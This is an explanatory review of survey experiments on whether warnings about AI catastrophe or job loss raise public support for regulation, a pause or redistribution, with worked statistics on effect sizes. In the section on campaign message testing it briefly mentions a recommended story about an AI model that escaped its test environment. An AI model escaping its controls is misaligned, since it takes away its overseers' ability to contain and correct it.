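# Why Raising Fear of AI Often Fails to Raise Support for AI Policy: The Evidence from Experiments

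## What does it mean for risk beliefs and policy support to come apart?

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, 2025) reported that American adults who read a forecast of job losses from artificial intelligence (AI) became more concerned about technological unemployment than those who read no forecast. It found no matching rise in support for retraining programmes, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone).

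The result is an example of a gap between risk beliefs and policy support. A risk belief is a judgement of how likely or severe some harm from AI is. Policy support is stated approval of government action, either general (more regulation) or specific (a six-month pause in AI development, a licensing agency, a spending programme). Menon and Zhang place their finding in a larger literature in which raising risk beliefs need not raise policy support, even though it seems natural that it would. People can come to feel closer to a risk without wanting more done about it.

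### How a survey experiment works

Most of the evidence on the gap between risk beliefs and policy support comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign respondents to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group reads or watches something about AI, such as a news article, a forecast or a video, while the control group sees nothing or something unrelated. Both groups then answer the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average in age, party, earlier opinions of AI and every other trait, measured or not. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the material caused the difference. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

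An ordinary poll cannot show whether fear of AI causes support for regulating it. If a poll finds that people who fear AI also favour regulation, the fear may have produced the support, or a general distrust of technology companies may have produced both.

A warning about AI usually does some of two things: it changes what respondents know, and it brings AI to the front of their minds. The treatment effect alone does not show which of these produced it. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews studies that change what respondents know. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes priming experiments, which bring a topic to mind before respondents answer a question about something else. Haaland and colleagues also discuss experimenter demand effects, which arise when respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer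 accordingly. These effects would be a poor explanation of the gap between risk beliefs and policy support, since respondents eager to please would presumably raise both answers.

Researchers measure effects on yes-or-no questions in percentage points. If 60% of the control group and 65% of the treatment group support a licensing agency, the effect is five points. For questions on different scales, researchers often use standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If answers on a seven-point worry scale have an SD of 1.5, a warning that raises the average from 4.0 to 4.3 has an effect of 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2 SD. Answers to a yes-or-no question also have an SD, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. At 60%, the SD is about 0.49, so a rise of five percentage points is an effect of about 0.1 SD.

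Every estimate also has sampling error. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 60%, chance alone can produce a four-point difference even if the material had no effect. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval for each estimated effect, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

### What the questions measure

"Concern about AI" and "support for action on AI" are loose phrases, and studies often run together outcomes that need not move as one:

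- Probability: how likely a respondent thinks a harm is, for example that AI will cause human extinction this century.
- Severity: how bad the harm would be if it happened.
- Worry: a feeling, which may be strong about unlikely things and weak about likely ones.
- Priority: where a respondent ranks AI among other problems, such as inflation or war.
- General demand for regulation: agreement that government should regulate AI, with no mechanism or cost attached.
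- Support for a named policy: approval of a particular pause, agency or programme.
- Willingness to pay or act: readiness to accept a higher tax, sign a petition or change a vote.

The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses separate seven-point questions to ask whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society and whether it requires regulation. Someone can answer 4, the midpoint, to the first and 7 to the second without contradiction, because a technology can do as much good as harm and still need rules, as cars and medicines do.

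An old dispute in risk research was about whether the probability and severity of a hazard affect people's responses in the same way. Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, asked people about hazards that ranged from trivial to fatal. Their ratings of "risk" mostly followed probability, so they rated the risk of catching a cold at least as high as the risk of getting AIDS, but their demand for risk reduction mostly followed severity. A study of home insurance customers gave the same result. Slovic (1999), in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, objected that an extensive literature shows that protective behaviour responds to both probability and severity. In a rejoinder, Sjöberg dismissed much of that literature as irrelevant and reported two new studies that again favoured severity.

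A warning about AI is meant to change people's estimate of a single hazard, and comparisons between hazards as different as colds and AIDS cannot show what happens when that estimate changes. The comparisons do give a reason to ask about both probability and severity. Nearly everyone already agrees that human extinction would be severe, so if Sjöberg is right, a message that raises only its estimated probability should do little to increase policy support.

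Greater worry can also go with weaker demand for policy. In a survey about transport accidents, Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo found that adults aged 18 to 30, the youngest group, worried more than older people about injuries from private transport but demanded less risk mitigation. The age groups differ in many ways besides worry, so the survey cannot explain why, but anyone using worry to predict demand for policy would have wrongly expected the youngest adults to demand more.

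In some experiments, beliefs about AI and support for policy change together. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment on 2,142 Americans and measured beliefs, policy preferences and behavioural intentions separately. A positive message about AI's effect on the environment made respondents more optimistic about that effect, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies.

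### Three ways the answers can separate

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask 1,000 people in each group whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and whether the government should set up an agency to license advanced AI systems. All the numbers in the tables below are invented.

In a belief-only shift, the message changes the risk belief and leaves policy support where it was.

| | Say catastrophe is likely | Support a licensing agency |
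|---|---|---|
| Control group | 30% | 60% |
| Read a warning | 40% | 61% |

The warning raised the risk belief by ten points and policy support by one point, each give or take four. Menon and Zhang's result follows this pattern when they pool their three forecasts. The confidence interval for policy support runs from about −3 to +5 points, so a result like this does not establish that the warning had no effect on policy support. Whether a true effect of five points would count as a failure depends on how much policy support should move when belief moves by ten, which has to be calculated separately.

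A policy-only shift is the reverse. Support for the agency rises although people see no more danger than before.

| | Say catastrophe is likely | Support a licensing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 30% | 60% |
| Read an argument for licensing | 30% | 68% |

In *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) had 1,041 working-age adults in Britain complete three office-style tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to do without it. Using ChatGPT did not make people more likely, on average, to expect to lose their jobs to technology or to a more skilled person, but it did increase their support for government-provided training.

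In the same experiment, whether policy support changes along with risk beliefs depends on which belief and which policy are compared. According to the 2024 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machine?*, agreement that AI poses a serious threat to humanity and agreement that government should limit some forms of AI both fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gap appears only between beliefs about personal job risk and support for training.

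Averages can also obscure opposite changes among women and men. In the control group, 13% of women and 8% of men thought they would probably lose their job to someone with better technological skills. Among those who used ChatGPT, 7% of women and 10% of men thought so. These changes offset each other, so the average effect was near zero. The whole increase in support for training came from men, whose fear had, if anything, risen. The numbers are small, and a two-point change among men could easily be due to chance, but this is a less clear example of policy support changing while risk beliefs stay the same than the averages suggest.

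The remaining pattern, a crossed ranking, appears only when researchers compare several messages. Both risk beliefs and policy support change, but different messages have the largest effect on each.

| | Say catastrophe is likely | Support a licensing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 30% | 60% |
| Read about human extinction | 45% | 64% |
| Read how licensing would work | 35% | 70% |

Here the extinction message raised belief in the risk by 15 points and policy support by 4, while the other message raised belief by 5 points and support by 10. Belief and support could still be linked, since both rose under both messages. But a campaign that chose the more alarming message would gain less support for the policy.

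### The expectation under test

All three patterns are surprising only if we assume that people who see more danger demand more protection. The best-known form of this assumption in political economy is the risk-insurance model, which Haslberger and colleagues describe in two steps. First, exposure to a technology makes workers think they are more likely to lose their job or income. This then leads them to demand more social insurance, such as unemployment benefits or retraining.

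The second step depends on self-interest. Suppose a scheme costs every worker $500 a year and pays $20,000 to anyone who loses a job. A worker who sees a 1% chance of losing a job this year can expect to get back 0.01 × $20,000 = $200 on average, and so has reason to oppose the scheme. At 5%, the expected payment is $1,000, and the same worker has reason to support it. The break-even point is 2.5%, or somewhat lower for people who dislike risk. A forecast that raised someone's estimate from 1% to 5% should therefore turn an opponent into a supporter. Raising it from 5% to 10% would not change the person's answer to a yes-or-no question, because they would already support the scheme.

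The model is older than the current debate about AI. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, connect it to a large literature on job risk and political preferences, including work from 2001 by Iversen and Soskice and by Moene and Wallerstein. They find mixed evidence on automation. One analysis of European survey data found that workers in more routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more supportive of redistribution. Another study, covering eight countries, found that workers at higher risk wanted more spending on unemployment benefits but not on pensions. Other studies found no link. Gallego and Kurer suggest that some of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement and some from real differences between countries.

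Part of the difficulty is that insurance is only one form of protection. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes policies that compensate workers for losing out from policies that slow the technology down. In its Spanish survey, workers who worried about technology showed little extra demand for compensation, but they did favour slowing the pace of change. A survey that asked only about unemployment benefits would have found a gap between concern and policy support, even though these workers wanted a different policy.

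The ChatGPT experiment contradicted the first step of the model, because exposure did not raise perceived personal risk on average. Haslberger and colleagues propose that their respondents expected to benefit from AI themselves and wanted help for people who would not. The fieldwork dates from July 2023, when ChatGPT was still new to most workplaces. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), from the University of St.Gallen, acknowledges that perceived job risk may rise as companies use AI more widely, and describes a plan to test whether the older logic then returns. People may also expect gains and losses at once, so Green, Grant and colleagues asked a representative sample in Great Britain about personal opportunities from AI as well as personal risks in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (2025).

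The model fits job loss better than catastrophe. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs, so those at greater personal risk have more to gain from it. A pause or a licensing agency, if it worked, would protect everyone equally, and no scheme could compensate anybody for extinction. Only the broader assumption carries over, which is that people value protection more when they perceive a greater danger.

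### Why the gap matters

Campaigners need to know whether that assumption is true. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for mobilising parts of the public to demand action on AI, to build support for policies that reduce its risks. It also discusses the barriers to mobilising people by talking about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control). Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), say their findings challenge the idea that making a technological threat feel more immediate will rally support for regulation or safety nets. Groups that oppose new rules also need to know whether public alarm is likely to lead to pressure for legislation.

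Much of the testing that campaigns rely on cannot show whether a message changes people's views of the danger or of any policy. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down to record their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with present harms such as lost jobs and harm to children, moves on to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and ends with catastrophe. The dial readings show which passages an audience likes, but measuring whether the story changed anyone's views would require comparison with a randomly chosen group that heard nothing.

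The gap matters for the study of public opinion because it bears on how people form political preferences. Gallego and colleagues point out that researchers often assume that subjective concern links exposure to a risk with demand for policy, but seldom measure that concern directly when the risk is technological. An experiment that measures both belief and policy support can test the link. If warnings reliably raise the belief without changing policy support, then much of the correlation in ordinary polls between fear of AI and support for regulating it must come from something else, such as party loyalty or a general distrust of technology.

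## Do warnings of AI catastrophe change support for regulation or a pause?

Warnings of catastrophe can raise both perceived risk and support for regulation, as Johanna Roniger found in an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. The experiment is also the most direct test of whether a more frightening message wins more support. The most frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, but it was not clearly better than the others at raising support for a regulatory agency.

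### Experiments with randomly assigned warnings

Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI, and the control group read none. Every article described rapid progress in AI and said that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or if the systems got out of control. The fear article dealt only with these dangers. The hope article gave more space to promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

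Respondents then rated existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They also rated the risk of large-scale harm short of extinction, and estimated how likely each was within five and ten years. The fear article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Fear-article readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1, and 9% of them chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group.

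Roniger measured policy support with two questions from a 2023 national poll. The first was about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Readers of all three articles supported the agency more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough that they could be due to chance. For the second question, respondents read a summary of different opinions on a six-month pause in some AI development and said whether they would support one. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a pause.

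The article that raised risk beliefs least was followed by the highest support for the agency, which looks a little like a crossed ranking. For the pause, the most frightening article ranked first on both risk beliefs and support. One plausible reason for the difference is that a pause appeals to anyone who is alarmed, while an agency appeals only to people who think it would work. Roniger's analysis of what lay behind the effects is consistent with this explanation.

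The experiment was too small to determine whether hope or fear produced more support for the agency. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two articles is about 0.16 SD, or eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question with support near 60%. A modest advantage for either could easily have gone undetected.

Roniger has acknowledged other weaknesses. Roniger had not run a study of this kind before, had one summer to write it up, tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and found it hard to choose between statistical methods. When a researcher tests many outcomes, a few will usually look significant by chance. The study also used only one article for each tone, and the articles differed in more than tone. For example, readers found the fear article less credible, which may have reduced its effect. These problems affect the comparison with the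 control group less, because all three articles raised support for the agency.

A larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, shows that the two effects can differ greatly in size even when both are real. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. The control group read a one-sentence definition of AI. The other two groups also read a mock news article of about 400 words, one group on the benefits of AI and the other on its risks. The risk article was mostly about everyday concerns such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment tested alarm about AI in general more than fear of catastrophe.

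All questions used seven-point scales. The risk article made people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life more negative by 0.80 points on average. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points, about a quarter as much. The significance level of that estimate implies a confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.37, so the true effect on views of regulation was probably above zero and less than half the effect on expectations.

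The same article lowered support for the further development of AI by 0.67 points, about three times as much as it raised support for federal regulation. People also agreed more, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, a statement that doesn't mention government. This pattern suggests that alarm led people to oppose AI and want scientists to be careful more than it led them to support federal rules.

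The benefits article improved expectations of AI by 0.40 points but did not reduce the perceived importance of regulation. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, however, good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation.

A flaw in the design could have distorted these effects. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the rule applied only to the treatment groups. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the benefits group and 877 in the risk group. If the rule removed many impatient people from the benefits and risk groups, those groups were no longer similar to the control group on average, and some of the differences in their answers may be due to that rather than to the articles.

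Very short warnings seem to have less effect. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues told some Americans in a single sentence that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read the sentence and 58% among those who read nothing.

Several headlines together can raise belief in catastrophic risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and methods were recorded in advance. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. Other groups saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*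 so that they would differ in content but not in style.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. This result is hard to interpret because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone could give a higher rating because AI now seemed more powerful, without thinking a catastrophe any more probable. Hoes and Gilardi recognised the problem after their first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effect they found consistently was still on perceived capability.

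The studies tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. In the third study, the estimated effect was slightly positive.

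In a side result that complicates the dispute over probability and severity, respondents rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, roughly the same as the impact of present harms. Some people may not have thought about the difference in magnitude, or a ten-point scale may not capture it. Warnings may be able to change perceived severity more than one would expect.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition calling for responsible AI development and willingness to sign it, and their second study added questions about AI governance and policies. The article reports no results for these outcomes, so it provides no evidence for or against a gap between risk beliefs and policy support. Because the data are public, another researcher could check whether the headlines that made AI seem more capable of catastrophe also made people more willing to sign the petition.

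### Asking the same people before and after

Another way to test a warning is to question the same people before and after it, as *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* did with American and Dutch participants who read news articles or watched videos about extinction from AI. This method is inexpensive, but without a control group it cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of answering the same question twice. Participants may also inflate the change by giving the answers they think the researchers want.

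A recent study of this kind appears to show a large gap between belief and priority. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

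The median estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%.

Most of that contrast comes from how the survey recorded answers. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The medians of 50% and 70% are the midpoints of those ranges, so any increase in the median would have appeared as a jump of at least 20 points. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. Agreement on priority could have risen by at most seven points, because 93% of respondents already agreed.

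A fairer comparison uses answers that had room to rise on both questions. On these measures, support for making the risk a global priority rose at least as much as belief in the risk. The share of people who strongly agreed that it should be a global priority rose by 12 points, from 73% to 85%, while the share who put the risk at 40% or more rose by 8 points, from 57% to 65%.

This audience was unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was also one of the two researchers. People can also consider the issue a global priority without supporting any particular policy.

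The changes were largest among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. If this pattern holds more widely, an experiment on people who have already heard the arguments will find smaller effects, regardless of how closely belief is linked to support for policy.

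The probability question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Many surveys leave this assumption out, which makes their answers harder to connect with policy. Someone who favours strong regulation and expects it to happen may give a low probability of catastrophe for that reason. Beliefs about the risk without intervention are more relevant to the question of whether to intervene.

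Short arguments about AI risk have moved people much less than the Harvard event did. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes an informal series of polls of about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average increase was about 1.3%.

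Even that small increase may overstate the arguments' effect, because some of the movement was noise. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute greatly to music-making, presented under the same heading about threats to humanity. Two of the real arguments were worse than this one at moving people's estimates upwards. People who answered with a slider also changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

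The results also depended on whether people saw counterarguments. In an early round, AI Impacts listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the researchers removed the objections, estimates rose slightly overall. Campaign messages usually meet opposition outside a survey, so an experiment with a one-sided warning may overstate the lasting change.

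AI Impacts did not ask about policy, but its polls show why finding no change in policy support can be uninformative. If an argument changes the average belief about risk by about one percentage point, most surveys could not detect the resulting change in policy support, even if beliefs about risk strongly affect it. A useful test needs a warning that clearly changes those beliefs, as Roniger's fear article did.

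Several differences may explain why that article had a larger effect than these arguments. It was longer, and respondents rated the level of risk rather than giving only a probability. Roniger also compared separate groups instead of asking the same people twice. People who have just estimated 10% may hesitate to say 20% a minute later.

Studies that ask people to report their own change of mind have the opposite problem. In a pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation of the AI industry. The most successful text was a story about humans gradually losing control of AI, although the differences between the four texts could have been due to chance.

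These are the most favourable results of any study of catastrophe warnings, and the least reliable. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, recruited 20 of the participants from friends and family. There was no control group, and three of the five possible answers to each question recorded an increase, while only one recorded a decrease. In the main AI Impacts poll, where people gave an estimate before and after reading, only a fifth raised their estimate. Much of the difference probably comes from asking people, just after they have read a text, whether it affected them.

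### Is extinction the weakest way to mobilise people?

Campaigners may care more about whether a message leads people to act than whether it changes their beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that existential risk is the weakest theme for getting people to act and that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead. The paper is a work of advocacy by people from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

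Its evidence includes a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

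This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because respondents cannot give all of them high marks. But the scores are only relative, so one theme would have come first and another last whether every message persuaded people to demand regulation or none did. The test also had no control group and did not measure risk beliefs or support for any policy, so it cannot show that warnings about extinction fail to change either.

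The test also relied on what people said they found compelling, which is a poor guide to what changes their minds. In the AI Impacts polls, people rated the dummy argument about music the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about a theme. One line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people chose messages on that theme as the most and least compelling about equally often. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about catastrophe, did better than those about existential risk. The low score may therefore reflect reactions to extinction scenarios, or to the three lines describing them, more than reactions to catastrophic risk in general. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of the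 six themes.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that the ranking arises because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the message test did not examine whether any of them accounts for the scores. The first explanation fits poorly with Roniger's experiment, where the article that dealt only with the dangers produced the largest increase in both risk beliefs and support for a pause.

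Other evidence supports the view that people worry more about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that participants in the headline experiments were much more worried about present risks than about possible future catastrophes. But this compares levels of worry, and a campaign needs to know how much a message changes them. The headlines about existential threats still made participants see AI as more capable of causing catastrophe.

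A British trial provides better evidence on what moves people to act because it randomly assigned them to read about different harms. The research group Social Change Lab ran the preregistered trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

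The ranking is strong evidence that, in Britain in early 2026, reading about extinction was less likely to make people want to act than reading about the other harms. It does not show that reading about extinction had no effect. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm against the most successful one, so a score of 14 could mean a small increase in willingness to act or none, depending on what people would have said after reading nothing. The petition figure combines all participants, so it does not show whether those who read about extinction signed less often.

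Willingness to act is also a different outcome from policy support. In its funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab noted that majorities already support stronger regulation and asked how to turn that support into participation. A message that fails to mobilise people may still change what they would accept from government.

Extinction ranks low as a theme with the public, but it may still persuade other audiences. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used arguments about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Nobody knows how many would have done so after a different argument, but these politicians did commit to policy, an outcome that none of the message tests measured.

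### How the policy question affects the answer

The wording of a policy question can affect support more than a warning does. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, describes a poll in which 57% of American voters supported banning a local data centre if the alternative was to build it without any AI-specific rules. When the alternative included mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. This 19-point difference came from the alternative offered and didn't require any change in voters' fear of AI.

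The questions in the catastrophe studies differ at least as much. Roniger compared the proposed agency to the FDA, which respondents already knew. In the *Science Communication* study, respondents said how important federal regulation was, with no agency or rule named. In the Harvard study, people judged a statement about priorities that didn't commit them to any policy. A warning that raised support on one of these questions might not raise it on another.

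The same applies to a pause. The 2023 poll from which Roniger took the question estimated that 51% of American adults would support one. In October 2025, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology was safe. The higher figure may reflect that condition, a change in opinion over the two years between the surveys, or both. Either way, an experiment that used the later question would have had less room to raise support.

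In the studies in the table below, warnings raised both risk beliefs and policy support wherever researchers reported both. The evidence for a gap is that the two did not rise in proportion and that the most frightening message did not always win the most support. Only Roniger randomly assigned people to read about catastrophe and then reported effects on both risk beliefs and specific policies, so this conclusion depends heavily on one experiment, which its author considers imperfect.

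| Study | Change in risk beliefs | Change in policy support or action | What people were asked about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger: 1,200 Americans, random assignment | Fear article raised them most, then mixed, then hope. Share choosing the highest risk level: 2% in control group, 9% after fear article | All three articles raised support for an agency. Fear article did most for a pause | A federal agency to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices; a six-month pause on some AI development |
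| *Science Communication* experiment: 3,165 Americans, random assignment | Expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative on a seven-point scale | Importance of regulation up 0.21 points on a seven-point scale | How important it is for the federal government to regulate AI's further development |
| Hoes and Gilardi: 10,800 Americans and Britons, random assignment | AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm up 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale | Measured, but no results in the article | A petition for responsible AI development; AI governance and policies |
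| Kestin and Soares: 89 people at a Harvard event, before and after | Mean probability up from 50.5% to 56.9% | Agreement up from 93% to 96%; strong agreement up from 73% to 85% | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" |
| AI Impacts: about 570 people, before and after | Average probability up about 1.3% in the main poll | Not measured | No policy question |
| Wilson: 100 people, self-reported change | 79% said they were more concerned | 81% said they were more supportive | "Has this reading impacted your views on federal regulation of the AI industry?" |
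| *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: 1,063 Americans, choice between messages | Not measured | Existential risk ranked last of six themes | No policy question; people chose the most and least compelling messages |
| Social Change Lab, as reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*: 3,467 Britons, random assignment | None reported | Extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act; over a quarter of all participants signed a petition | A petition for AI regulation |

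## Do warnings about job loss and other everyday harms change support for government action?

Experiments on job loss provide the clearest examples of people changing their beliefs about risk without increasing their support for policy. In three early experiments, reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang gave Americans information about the threat that automation poses to jobs. Participants updated their beliefs about automation but did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for future disruption, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

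Zhang also tested whether the information changed whom people blamed. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) explains that many people blame immigration and trade for the loss of American jobs, although automation is far more likely to take them. If people blamed immigration and trade only because they didn't know this, learning about automation should have softened their views on both. None of the three experiments found that it did. Only Zhang's result on preparing workers is evidence of a gap, because someone could keep blaming immigrants while also wanting more retraining.

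The evidence from Zhang's study is uncertain. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, describe it as inconclusive about policy preferences, although the Berkman Klein Center states without qualification that the threat of automation does not change them.

### Forecasts of when AI will take jobs

Zhang returned to the question with Anil Menon in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to UC Merced. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no forecast.

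Respondents then estimated when automation would take their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and gave their views on policies including a universal basic income, retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which deals with how distance in time affects people's judgements. Only the forecast for 2060, 36 years away, significantly raised worry about job loss, even though one would expect a threat two years away to alarm people more. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim that AI was about to take their jobs, but they did not test this.

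The odd ranking may also be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on a comparison with the control group was about 0.11 SD. The 2026 and 2030 forecasts could have had nearly the same effect as the 2060 forecast and still missed statistical significance.

Pooling the three forecasts gives a more sensitive test. In this comparison, concern rose but policy support did not change, according to the abstract published by UC Merced. With about 1,830 people in the combined group and 610 in the control group, the margin of error is about 0.09 SD, or between four and five percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The experiment would probably have detected a shift in policy support of 0.15 SD but missed one of 0.05 SD.

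The forecasts were also a weak treatment, since they raised concern only modestly and did not meaningfully change people's views on when job losses would happen. Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". If they are right, there is less of a gap between concern and policy support to explain, because people whose beliefs about the risk hardly changed had little reason to change their policy views. A better test would use information that people accept and that is relevant to their own prospects.

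### Information about a person's own job

Golin and Rauh ran a test of this kind in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They asked 4,284 American workers and job-seekers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%, and 38% put the chance above 50%.

About half of the respondents then saw a figure for their own occupation, while the control group saw no figure. The figure was the average answer workers in similar jobs had given in a 2020 survey, so it measured other workers' fears rather than the true risk. Golin and Rauh told some respondents that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford and told others that it was the opinion of people like them. The screen also compared the figure with the respondent's own guess, in red if the news was bad and in green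 if it was good.

Whether a figure is good or bad news depends on what the person expected. If the figure for an occupation is 40%, it is bad news for a worker who had guessed 10% and good news for one who had guessed 70%. Among the people who saw a figure, about 55% got bad news, and the figure was on average only 2.4 percentage points above their guess. Comparing everyone who saw a figure with everyone who did not would therefore have mixed the effects of bad news with the effects of good news.

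To separate them, Golin and Rauh estimated an equation that, leaving out the control variables, amounts to:

effect on policy support = β + ω × (figure shown − own guess)

Here β is the effect of seeing any figure, and ω is the extra effect of a figure 100 percentage points above the person's guess. The main measure of policy support is an index of preferences for redistribution, which covers income tax, a tax on income generated by robots, unemployment benefits, early retirement and a basic income. For this index, β was 0.06 SD and ω was 0.22 SD. For the worker who guessed 10% and saw 40%, support for redistribution would rise by 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.22 ≈ 0.13 SD. For the colleague who guessed 70%, the two effects roughly cancel out.

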